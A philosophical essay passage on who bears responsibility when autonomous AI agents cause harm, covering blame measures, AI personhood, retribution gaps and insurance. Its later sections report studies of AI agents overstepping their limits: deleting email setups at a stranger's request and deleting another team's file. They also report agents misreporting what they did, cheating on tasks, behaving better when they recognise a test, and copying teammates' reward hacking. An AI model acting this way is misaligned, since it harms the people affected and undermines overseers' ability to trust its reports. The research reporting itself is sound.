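Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead shifts responsibility away from the developer. He relies on Promise Theory, a formal account of how independent parties cooperate, whose basic rule is that nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf. He argues from this that whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it, which he calls the *downstream principle*. A language model proposes a step, but the agent software doesn't have to carry it out, and the agent's owner doesn't have to run the software. In Burgess's account, the model's provider must make its best effort to keep its advertised promises and is responsible for serious bugs, but the owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent.

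The principle is more convincing when the recipient could have examined what they accepted. When an agent runs unattended overnight, software accepts the model's proposals and no person sees them. Burgess admits that users may have agreed to the provider's terms "with only half a thought". Shambaugh bore the harm without having accepted anything.

Placing all the responsibility on the user may also be unfair. AIhub cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A clerk whose employer told them to start the agent could easily end up in that position.

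None of this depends on whom people blame in experiments or what the law requires of developers, but it raises the question of whether a developer's responsibility reduces the user's.

### Whether one share shrinks as others join

*Who is responsible*, an article in Indiana University's philosophy newsletter, considers a Shirley Jackson story in which a village of about 300 people stones one of its members to death. If the villagers divide the blame equally, each gets 1/300 of it, which seems too little for murder. Someone who wanted to kill could also reduce their guilt to almost nothing by recruiting enough helpers. A company that deploys agents could similarly reduce its share of the blame by buying the parts from more suppliers.

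The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejects the assumption behind this strategy. In a passage that Kiener quotes, he writes that "responsibility is not to be cut up, like a pie". He holds that a person can be fully responsible for a harm without being the only one who is, because the presence of another wrongdoer is no excuse. If the insurer's clerk had ignored a warning about confused names, no amount of carelessness by the developer would change that.

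Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* starts from the idea that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends partly on how much they contributed to causing it. On this view, another person's involvement can affect one's responsibility by changing how much one's own act contributed. Kiener thinks this argument confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. If two assassins each fire a bullet and both bullets are needed to kill the victim, neither has caused half a death.

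Kiener accepts that a smaller contribution may make someone less responsible. But he argues that people either have to answer for a harm or they don't, so a small contribution can at most weaken their duty to answer or let victims turn to others first.

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If a leak costs a client $40,000 and the developer pays $30,000, the accountant owes at most the remaining $10,000. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem requires the shares of responsibility to add up to the whole, so someone who agrees with Zimmerman has a reason to reject that condition even if they think someone is to blame for every harm.

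List's case for corporate responsibility also seems to assume that shares of responsibility can be added up, since he argues that the responsibility of all the individuals together may fall short of what the harm calls for. He could avoid this assumption by comparing the company with a single person who had done the same thing, and asking whether anyone deserves as much blame as that person would.

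### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that doesn't divide a fixed total. They count an act as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would depend on the act in some variation of what happened. (Their full definition has further conditions, to rule out variations that would make almost anything a cause.) If the act is a cause, its *degree of responsibility* is

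1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. If the act isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote is decisive, because the candidate would still win 10 to 1 if one voter switched. A given vote would become decisive only if five other voters switched, making the result 6 to 5. The number of switches needed is k, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. If responsibility were instead divided among the voters, their shares would add up to 1 in both.

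Suppose a user starts an agent, the agent attacks a stranger, and the attack would not have happened if the user hadn't started it. No other change is needed to make the start decisive, so k is 0 and the user's degree of responsibility is 1. On this measure, the agent's autonomy does not reduce the user's responsibility. The degree is still 1 if the agent took a thousand steps by itself, or if it chose its own goals as well as the means, because none of this would have happened without the start.

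A user's degree of responsibility can be lower when another agent would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose two users' agents send the same confidential file to the same stranger at the same moment. Neither user's decision to start their agent was decisive, because the stranger would have received the file from the other agent. Each decision would have been decisive after one change, namely the other user not starting their agent, so each user has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

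A developer's degree of responsibility can depend on how we describe the situation. Suppose the user would have chosen a rival model if the developer hadn't released its own, and the rival would have made the same attack. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock would have done so. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may imagine her not throwing and Billy throwing but missing, and 1/2 if we rule this out because Billy's throw was accurate. The developer's degree likewise depends on whether we may imagine the user leaving the rival model unused.

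The measure also does not track the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper by Halpern, considers one voter with a single vote and another with 1,000 votes. If the big voter can split the votes 500 to 500, the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the big voter has to cast them all the same way, the small voter can never be decisive and has a degree of 0.

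Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. Their measure also gives Shambaugh a degree of responsibility of 1 if accepting the agent's code would have prevented its attack on him. So the measure can't establish that a user deserves blame, but it shows that responsibility can be defined so that it comes in degrees and doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more autonomous.

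### Blame and what the user believed

Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. They take every situation the person considered possible, multiply its probability by the person's degree of responsibility in it, and add up the results:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and nine have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks it equally likely that any of the ten has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

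An accountant who starts the agent believing there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a leak that night has a degree of blame of 1/2,000 for a leak. An accountant who is certain that agents never leak has a degree of blame of 0, which seems too generous to someone who is ignorant of the risk. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow us to calculate blame from what the person should have believed. They mention a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, although the medical literature documents the danger well.

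An agent's autonomy can raise or lower the user's degree of blame. It can lower blame because it makes a particular harmful act harder to foresee. But a user who knows that an agent is unpredictable should think some kind of harm more likely, and is therefore more to blame for that kind of harm.

The measure does not fully account for blame. It assigns the same number to an accountant who could have prevented the leak with ten minutes' work and one who would have had to stay up all night, as long as both thought a leak equally likely. We still need a test of negligence to distinguish them.

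### Holding the agent to account

Courts could also hold an agent accountable without assuming that it has a mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. For instance, an agent might be able to make contracts and incur penalties without being conscious or having the right to vote. The paper's main precedent is maritime law. Shipowners may be abroad or hide behind shell companies, so courts allow claims against the ship itself. If the owners don't satisfy the claim, a court can have the ship sold to pay for the damage. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

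The paper borrows another idea from Roman law. Slave owners could give an enslaved person a fund called a *peculium* to do business with, and the law limited the owner's liability to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be money or insurance that an agent must have before it may operate.

A simpler solution would be to require every agent to have a responsible human or company. According to the paper, this is insufficient because owners die or hide, and because an owner who can be found may argue that they couldn't foresee or control what the agent decided. That defence is Matthias's argument. A law could reject it, as many laws already do when they make people pay without fault.

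The paper gives several purposes for penalising an agent: to deter other agents, to satisfy people's wish for retribution, and to remove or correct a faulty agent. Removing or correcting MJ Rathbun wouldn't have required personhood, since its user could switch it off or edit its instructions. Sparrow doubts whether a machine can suffer, which is a problem for retribution. Deterrence works only if agents respond to what happens to other agents, and a penalised agent may be able to copy itself and get new credentials. The paper compares this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to escape an old company's debts. So the clearest benefit of personhood is that victims would have a fund to claim from when no owner can be found.

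List goes further and suggests that an AI system could become a moral agent, able to reason about what it ought to do as well as pursue goals. He compares its makers to the parents of an adult, who helped form their child but aren't normally responsible for what the child does. But we excuse the parents partly because the adult child can take the blame, so the comparison assumes that an AI system could take the blame too.

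List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or somebody has agreed to take over their liability. Da Silva (2022) replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that requiring moral agency is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. Da Silva adds that agreements to take over liability would work only by applying ordinary rules of group responsibility, so AI wouldn't need special rules.

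### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible. Put simply, the argument is:

1. Only something that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. This requires mental states that mean something to the one who has them, and an ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Having these is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
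4. Language models have neither.
5. So language models can't be morally responsible.

Keshet explains the second premise by comparing a model's output to a thermometer's reading. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is when they wrongly believe there is a dog in the yard.

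The title refers to how a model produces text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software usually selects one at random according to these probabilities. The same instructions might therefore lead an agent to attack a maintainer on one run and thank him on another. Keshet points out that this randomness isn't choice. That seems right, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because software can also select the most probable token every time, and nobody thinks this would make a model more or less responsible.

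The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and Keshet's support for it is mixed. Keshet argues that models learn statistical patterns in text and have no contact with what the words refer to. Keshet also writes that sampling happens only after training. This is true of the initial stage, when a model learns to predict text, but developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, where a model samples actions and the developer adjusts it according to the results. An agent trained on whether its code ran or failed has had some contact with the consequences of its output.

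We could also describe a person's brain as cells passing signals, but this wouldn't show that the person never chooses anything. In reply to a related objection, Keshet says that even if a model had the same functional organisation as a mind, its states might not mean anything to it. That may be true, but then we need another way to tell which systems have states that mean something to them, and Keshet doesn't provide one.

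*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025) avoids this question by treating responsibility as a role that people and machines share within a larger system. The paper describes an approach in which an AI learns ethical guidelines and uses formal logic to check its decisions. An agent might well have a role in preventing harm, but it doesn't follow that it is appropriate to blame the agent if it fails.

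Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This doesn't follow from Keshet's numbered argument, which concerns only the models. Sparrow also thought that machines can't be responsible, but concluded that perhaps nobody is. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an inference similar to Keshet's, in which accountability has to shift to a human to avoid a responsibility gap, because a machine can give the causes of what it did but not moral reasons. Wanting to avoid a gap isn't evidence that someone is responsible.

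### Whether accountable machines let people off

Holding an agent responsible need not reduce the blame its users and developers deserve, though many people worry that it would let them escape responsibility. Blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them, so a developer who skipped an obvious test is at fault whether or not the agent is at fault too.

The worry is more serious when it concerns money. Suppose an accountant's agent has a fund of $5,000 and leaks a client's records, which costs the client $40,000. A rule that limits the accountant's liability to the fund leaves the client $35,000 short, while the accountant keeps whatever the agent earned. A better rule would pay the client from the fund first and make the accountant or the developer pay the rest, so that the people who profit from the agent remain liable.

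People may also excuse themselves by blaming the agent. MJ Rathbun's account did this for its user in a comment disputing that an operator is responsible for an agent. It is unclear whether the user had any part in that comment, but the agent would have lost nothing by accepting the blame, and a user who wanted such a comment could have asked for it.

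## Whether a gap would matter, and whether some should be accepted

Suppose a careful user's agent attacks a stranger, the developer had tested the agent properly, and the agent isn't the kind of thing one can blame. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, but whether that would be bad is a separate question.

There are several reasons to think a responsibility gap would matter. The victim may have nobody to ask for compensation, an apology or an explanation. People may take less care with agents if they expect to escape blame. And anyone who is angry about the harm will want to punish somebody, even though nobody deserves it.

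### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher builds an argument on the wish to punish. He writes about robots, but the argument applies equally to software that acts without human control:

1. When people see a moral harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm of this kind.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or the people who made them.
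4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. So the wish to punish will often have no proper target. This is the *retribution gap*.

Danaher supports the first premise by citing experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. Other experiments suggest that people who say they favour deterrence still tend to punish according to what the offender deserves.

In Danaher's view, people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. So there can be a retribution gap even when someone is to blame for ordinary carelessness. The accountant who skipped one morning check and ruined a client was negligent, but hardly deserves a punishment that would match the client's anger.

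Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation. An insurer can compensate a victim when nobody at fault can pay, but nobody can deserve punishment in someone else's place. He considers treating a company's senior managers like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. As a warning, he cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

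Danaher concedes that the gap needn't trouble a *retributivist*, someone who believes that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries instead that frustrated people may pick a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. Companies might even design robots to attract blame so that they can avoid it.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that we shouldn't trust the wish to punish. Following the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, he argues that anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them had useful consequences. If so, we would feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not they do, so the feeling is no evidence that they do. He recommends practising a rule in advance: if a robot does harm and I can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution isn't the right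 response.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, but the vans belonged to a different company, Waymo. Kraaijeveld thinks this looks like scapegoating, though he allows that nobody can be sure what the attackers were thinking. The crash also may not have left a gap in responsibility, because the Uber car had a test driver who was there to take over if necessary.

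This reply doesn't defeat Danaher's argument, which depends on the wish to punish being common, not on its being correct. Kraaijeveld agrees that the wish is common, which is why he wants people to control it. He also accepts that his debunking argument extends to human wrongdoing. If it works, Shambaugh's sense that a malicious human author would deserve to suffer is no better as evidence of what someone deserves than his anger at an agent's user. Kraaijeveld accepts that retribution might still be justified on other grounds.

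### Why a gap might be harmless

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why a gap should be considered a problem. He starts from the point that a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice. An engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out what could go wrong is to blame if it injures someone, however unpredictable the vehicle was. So gaps, if there are any, arise only where everyone involved took due care.

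This largely answers the worry about deterrence. We can still blame and punish careless users and developers, and demand compensation from them. A gap protects only people who were careful, and we don't need to deter their conduct.

But careful people can still run an agent more than they should. In the earlier example, the accountant's morning check still leaves clients with an expected loss of $2 per night. If running the agent overnight is worth only $1 to the accountant, it would be better to turn it off. Learned Hand's test gives this result only if turning the agent off counts as a precaution. Due care then includes asking whether the agent is worth running at all, which someone who uses it for convenience may never do.

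Königs admits that it is often unclear what due care requires, especially with a new technology, so we will sometimes blame people who were careful enough and excuse people who weren't. He regards this as a difficulty in finding out who is responsible, not a true gap. That seems right, but the difficulty still weakens deterrence, because users who expect to be excused on the grounds that nobody knew what to check have less reason to check anything.

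Königs points out that people who aren't to blame may still owe victims compensation. He also replies to Sparrow's claim that killing people when nobody is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. He argues that a government can show respect in other ways, such as by building a monument to those its weapons killed, and that saving even one life matters more than the message sent by using a weapon. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar point about funerals, which affirm the worth of the dead without accusing anyone. It adds that a programmer can sometimes stop a system from repeating a mistake even when nobody is a candidate for punishment.

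A living victim may want something more specific than a monument. Shambaugh, for example, could reasonably want the user to say publicly, under their own name, that the post was false and should never have appeared. But a blameless user can do that too. The only thing missing may then be someone to blame, and Königs finds it odd to wish there were more blameworthy people just so that we could satisfy our wish to blame.

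Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. The dispute is partly about words. Königs uses "gap" for any case in which nobody is responsible because the machine acted autonomously. He says in a note that he would deny that gaps exist if the word implied that someone ought to be held responsible.

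Champagne also argues that no amount of care would let anyone foresee what a truly autonomous machine would do. He means a machine with something like free will, and he says that nobody has built one yet. Even with such a machine, a user could take precautions, such as denying it access to a blog so that it can't publish an attack there.

### Sparing people a tragic choice

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are good. In a *tragic choice*, two serious moral claims conflict, and the person choosing has to sacrifice one. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will feel that they failed the other, even if they chose as well as anyone could.

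Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. Some convince themselves that there was no conflict. Some make the choice and live with the guilt. Others hand the choice to someone else, but that may only move the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to.

Danaher assumes that a machine doesn't suffer, so if a hospital lets one decide which patient gets treatment, nobody has to feel guilty about the choice. But this works only if we don't then blame the staff for the machine's decision, which means accepting a gap in responsibility.

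The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who hand over a decision are as responsible for the result as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that they may be responsible for delegating without being responsible for the result. When two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field, for example, they do it so that neither of them decides where the line goes. Danaher adds that people often shouldn't be blamed for the outcome of a tragic choice. This is a large concession, because if a doctor making the same choice wouldn't have deserved blame, using the machine removes no blame and only makes it easier for the doctor not to feel guilty.

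Drawing lots could provide the same relief. Danaher agrees that lots are sometimes best, but thinks that other choices, such as how to divide money among hospitals, require weighing many considerations. He also concedes that machines can make a choice harder to bear, since a programmer may have to state exactly how much one person's claim counts against another's. He would therefore sometimes prefer a system that doesn't reveal how it weighs competing claims. That would spare the staff, but it could deprive a patient's family of the explanation that Kiener thinks victims have a right to.

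Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the conflicting claims into account. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. He also worries that people who delegate too much will lose the ability to make moral decisions.

Without these restrictions, anyone looking for an excuse could use the argument. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term *agency laundering* for obscuring one's own responsibility by letting a technology act and using it to keep others from demanding an explanation. If MJ Rathbun's user arranged for the agent's account to dispute that operators are responsible, that would be an example.

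### Sparing people from doing wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that a gap can be good even without a tragic choice. They imagine a government deciding whether officials or an AI system should process applications for financial aid. The two are equally accurate, and both wrongly turn some people away. When an official does this, there is a wrongdoer as well as a victim, and being a wrongdoer is bad for the official. It can lead to guilt or dismissal, and Munch and colleagues think it makes the official's life go worse even if nobody finds out.

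To support this, they ask us to imagine that Anna and Dora are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who fought back in self-defence, but neither remembers who started it and nobody will ever know. Anna's parents would still hope that Anna didn't start it.

If the AI system processes the applications, there are just as many victims but fewer wrongdoers. Munch and colleagues consider this a reason to use the system, though one that other reasons may outweigh. They assume that responsibility gaps exist and that a government can create one deliberately. Someone who thinks that choosing the system makes the government responsible for its errors will reject that assumption.

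One objection is that doing right makes a person's life go better, and automation removes that benefit too. Munch and colleagues reply that wrongs may count for more, and that some people are likely to do more wrong than right. Suppose a right decision adds 10 points to an official's well-being and a wrong one subtracts 10. An official who gets 4 in 10 decisions right loses an average of 2 points per decision (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2) and would be better off not deciding.

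But this is a weak argument for replacing competent officials. One who gets 9 in 10 decisions right averages +8. Replacing this official would be better only if a wrong decision were more than nine times as bad as a right one is good. Many mistakes also involve no wrongdoing. For example, an official who turns someone away because of a convincing forgery may have done nothing wrong.

### When the user only wanted convenience

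Danaher's case for relief doesn't apply to MJ Rathbun's user, who wanted an agent that would fix bugs without sending messages about it. No serious moral claims were in conflict, and being spared some messages is not like being spared guilt over a patient's death. The agent didn't face a tragic choice either, since it could have moved on to another bug when Shambaugh closed its request.

Danaher's argument could also apply to some users. Suppose a charity has enough emergency money for ten of the forty families who applied, and a volunteer leaves an agent to choose among them overnight. If the agent is reliable and the charity discussed the matter beforehand, perhaps nobody should blame the volunteer for which families missed out. But if the agent also publishes the families' names, the argument doesn't apply to that harm, because publishing them was not part of the tragic choice.

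The argument from wrongdoing applies more widely, since it doesn't require a dilemma. If the user had written the post about Shambaugh, they would have been guilty of malice, and their life is presumably better without that. But Munch and colleagues compare two ways of doing the same task with the same errors. Without an agent, this user might never have proposed any code to Matplotlib, let alone attacked a maintainer. In that case, starting the agent didn't save anyone from wrongdoing and led to a new victim. Delegating can also tempt people to do wrong, since experiments have found that people cheat more readily when a machine does it for them.

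Königs's argument better fits cases where the user started the agent for convenience, because it doesn't depend on the user's reason for starting it. But it justifies tolerating a gap only if the user took due care and the victim doesn't have to bear the loss alone.

### Insurance in place of blame

Danaher's 2022 article suggests that when delegating a tragic choice causes serious unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. The moral case for such a fund looks at least as strong for ordinary users. All 10,000 careful accountants impose the same risk on their clients and enjoy the same convenience, and it is a matter of luck whose agents cause the year's 125 leaks. It seems unfair that the unlucky ones should each pay $40,000 for doing what all the others did. If everyone shares the cost, each pays

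125 × $40,000 ÷ 10,000 = $500 a year,

or $2 for each of the 250 nights. An accountant who gets less than $2 worth of convenience from a night's use then has a reason to turn the agent off. The prospect of blame for carelessness didn't reliably provide that reason.

But the fund would still need to assign some blame. An accountant who stops doing the morning check saves $10 worth of time per night but costs the fund $18. If all of them stopped, there would be ten times as many leaks and each accountant would owe $5,000 a year. To prevent this, the fund could charge careless users more or reclaim money from them, but then somebody would have to judge who was careless.

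Money would make up for only part of the harm to Shambaugh. A fund could pay for any work he lost and the time he spent defending himself, though it is hard to put a price on strangers believing falsehoods about him. Payment wouldn't retract the post or show whether anyone had ordered it. The fund's administrators could help victims find out who gave the orders, if anyone did, by requiring users to register their agents, keep the transcripts and hand them over when a victim makes a claim. They would also have to decide whether to pay the victims of users who never joined, because someone who runs an agent anonymously as a social experiment is unlikely to buy insurance.

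If the transcripts showed that the user had ordered the attack, no payment would take away Shambaugh's grounds for resentment. But if they showed that the user had been careful and that nobody could have expected the attack, Shambaugh could receive compensation, an explanation and a public correction, and would lack only someone to blame. Königs would say that Shambaugh is missing nothing he should want. Danaher's retribution gap suggests that Shambaugh or his supporters might keep looking for someone to blame anyway.

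## How much users can foresee and control once the agent is running

Matthias's argument applies when a careful user's agent does harm that no sensible precaution would have prevented. How often this happens depends on how agents fail in practice and on what users can still control after they walk away.

### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos* reports attempts to break six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents email, a chat service and unrestricted use of the command line. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

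Many of the eleven documented failures began with a request from someone other than the owner. The agents did harmless-looking chores for almost anyone who asked, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another withheld a Social Security number in one exchange and disclosed it in a later one. Two agents kept up a conversation with each other for at least nine days. An agent given a small monitoring job started background programs that would never stop, then reported the job done.

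In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested wiping its whole email setup and did so once this person confirmed. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash was right to ask for confirmation before a drastic step, but it should have asked its owner.

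False reports like this one came up repeatedly. Ash also announced over a dozen times that it had stopped responding, and then answered the next message. An owner who relied on such a report might once have had a good excuse for missing the harm, but that excuse is weaker now that researchers have published examples.

The agents also refused improper requests in several tests. One wouldn't forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher presented the request, and another wouldn't alter stored emails directly. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough. They didn't try to estimate how often agents fail, and their participants were trying to cause trouble. An agent that answers routine mail from well-meaning people might run for months without any of these failures. People also initiated most of the agents' actions,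 so the study is better evidence about agents that strangers can reach than about agents left alone.

Owners who were present had a lot of control. After a researcher pressed the agent Ash into agreeing to leave the chat server, a single message from its owner reversed the decision. But owners who were present didn't always understand what was happening. One panicked and shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with another, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

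### What users had expected

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in everyday use, drawing on 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It focuses on *delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. These include cases where the agent finishes the task, but not cases where it simply isn't able to do it. The researchers read posts with a language model's help to draw up 23 categories of failure, then used the model to classify the whole collection. This identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

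| What users had expected of the agent | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| To stop when it was finished or stuck, and not to waste time or money | 29.0% |
| To follow instructions and the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| To give a true account of its actions, tools and sources | 17.3% |
| To stay within the task, and to ask when it should | 15.7% |
| To admit uncertainty and not to flatter | 6.8% |
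| To keep private information private | 2.5% |
| To solve the problem and not just pass the check | 1.9% |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People post about problems that annoy them and can't post about ones they never noticed. The categories also depend on what the user minds, so if an agent insults a stranger and its user doesn't care, the data won't include that as a failure.

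In 13.0% of the reports, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a database although its user had told it not to make changes. A user who forbids a harm has foreseen at least that kind of harm, so lack of foresight is no excuse. If the user was at fault, it was for giving the agent access to something valuable and relying on an instruction alone to protect it.

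Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios about five of the categories. The users considered bypassing a security control and exposing private information the most serious failures. Across the 23 categories, they expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Only 5 of the 17 users who read about bypassed security controls had known an agent to do this, and only 1 of the 14 who read about exposed information had known of a case. Some of the others may have had such a failure without noticing.

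Asked to describe a failure from memory before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one, and together their answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, at least one person recognised each category from experience. So a user may have experienced a failure that should have warned them but not think of it when setting up the next agent, which is a poor excuse under the knowledge condition. Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious, and were more willing to delegate again, than those who had only read about it.

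### How closely users watch

Anthropic has measured how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI, the agent typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The newsletter Latent Space puts the figure for experienced users above 50% and adds that they interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new users.

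Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This may be a better way to supervise an agent, since someone who approves hundreds of steps in a row probably stops reading them. But it requires the user to be there, so a user who turns on automatic approval and goes to bed has given up both ways of supervising.

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they had some reason to trust it more.

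Users have since been handing over larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

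Most business use still happens during office hours, though. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly AI use by businesses fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of company card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The data are stronger evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because someone can start an agent on a weekday morning and not check it until late afternoon.

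Companies may also be getting more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents let the agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% a month earlier. Some of this large one-month drop may come from differences in who answered.

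### How small risks add up

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published test results on how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, so it can harm other people. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

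Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

If an agent cheats with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in n runs is

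1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Someone who starts an agent every weeknight reaches 50 runs in ten weeks.

| Model | Chance of cheating per run | Expected number of cheating runs in 50 | Chance of at least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | About 2 | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4 | 98% |

On these figures, a user of any of the three models could reasonably be surprised if the agent cheated on a given night. Over ten weeks, though, at least one instance of cheating should not surprise a user of the second or third model.

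The rates come from tests, however. Everyday work may offer agents fewer opportunities to cheat, but they may also cheat more there, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test saying that it was part of a benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, a result peralice calls very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports on Anthropic's audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, signs that the model took the situation for a test were linked to a choice it made. Much cheating also harms only the user who wanted the work done properly.

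Independence is an even more doubtful assumption. Gray Swan's rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and an agent may cheat often in one and never in the rest. If all of Astra's cheating happened in a single scenario, it would cheat in 25 × 0.8% = 20% of runs there. An agent that did that task every night would almost certainly cheat at least once within 50 nights, while one that did any of the other 24 tasks would never cheat. If users were spread evenly over the tasks, 4% of them would be affected, not 33%. Users can't tell from the average rate which group they are in.

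### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Runs also stop being independent when agents can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it. Agents could obey by submitting correct code anyway or by reporting the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

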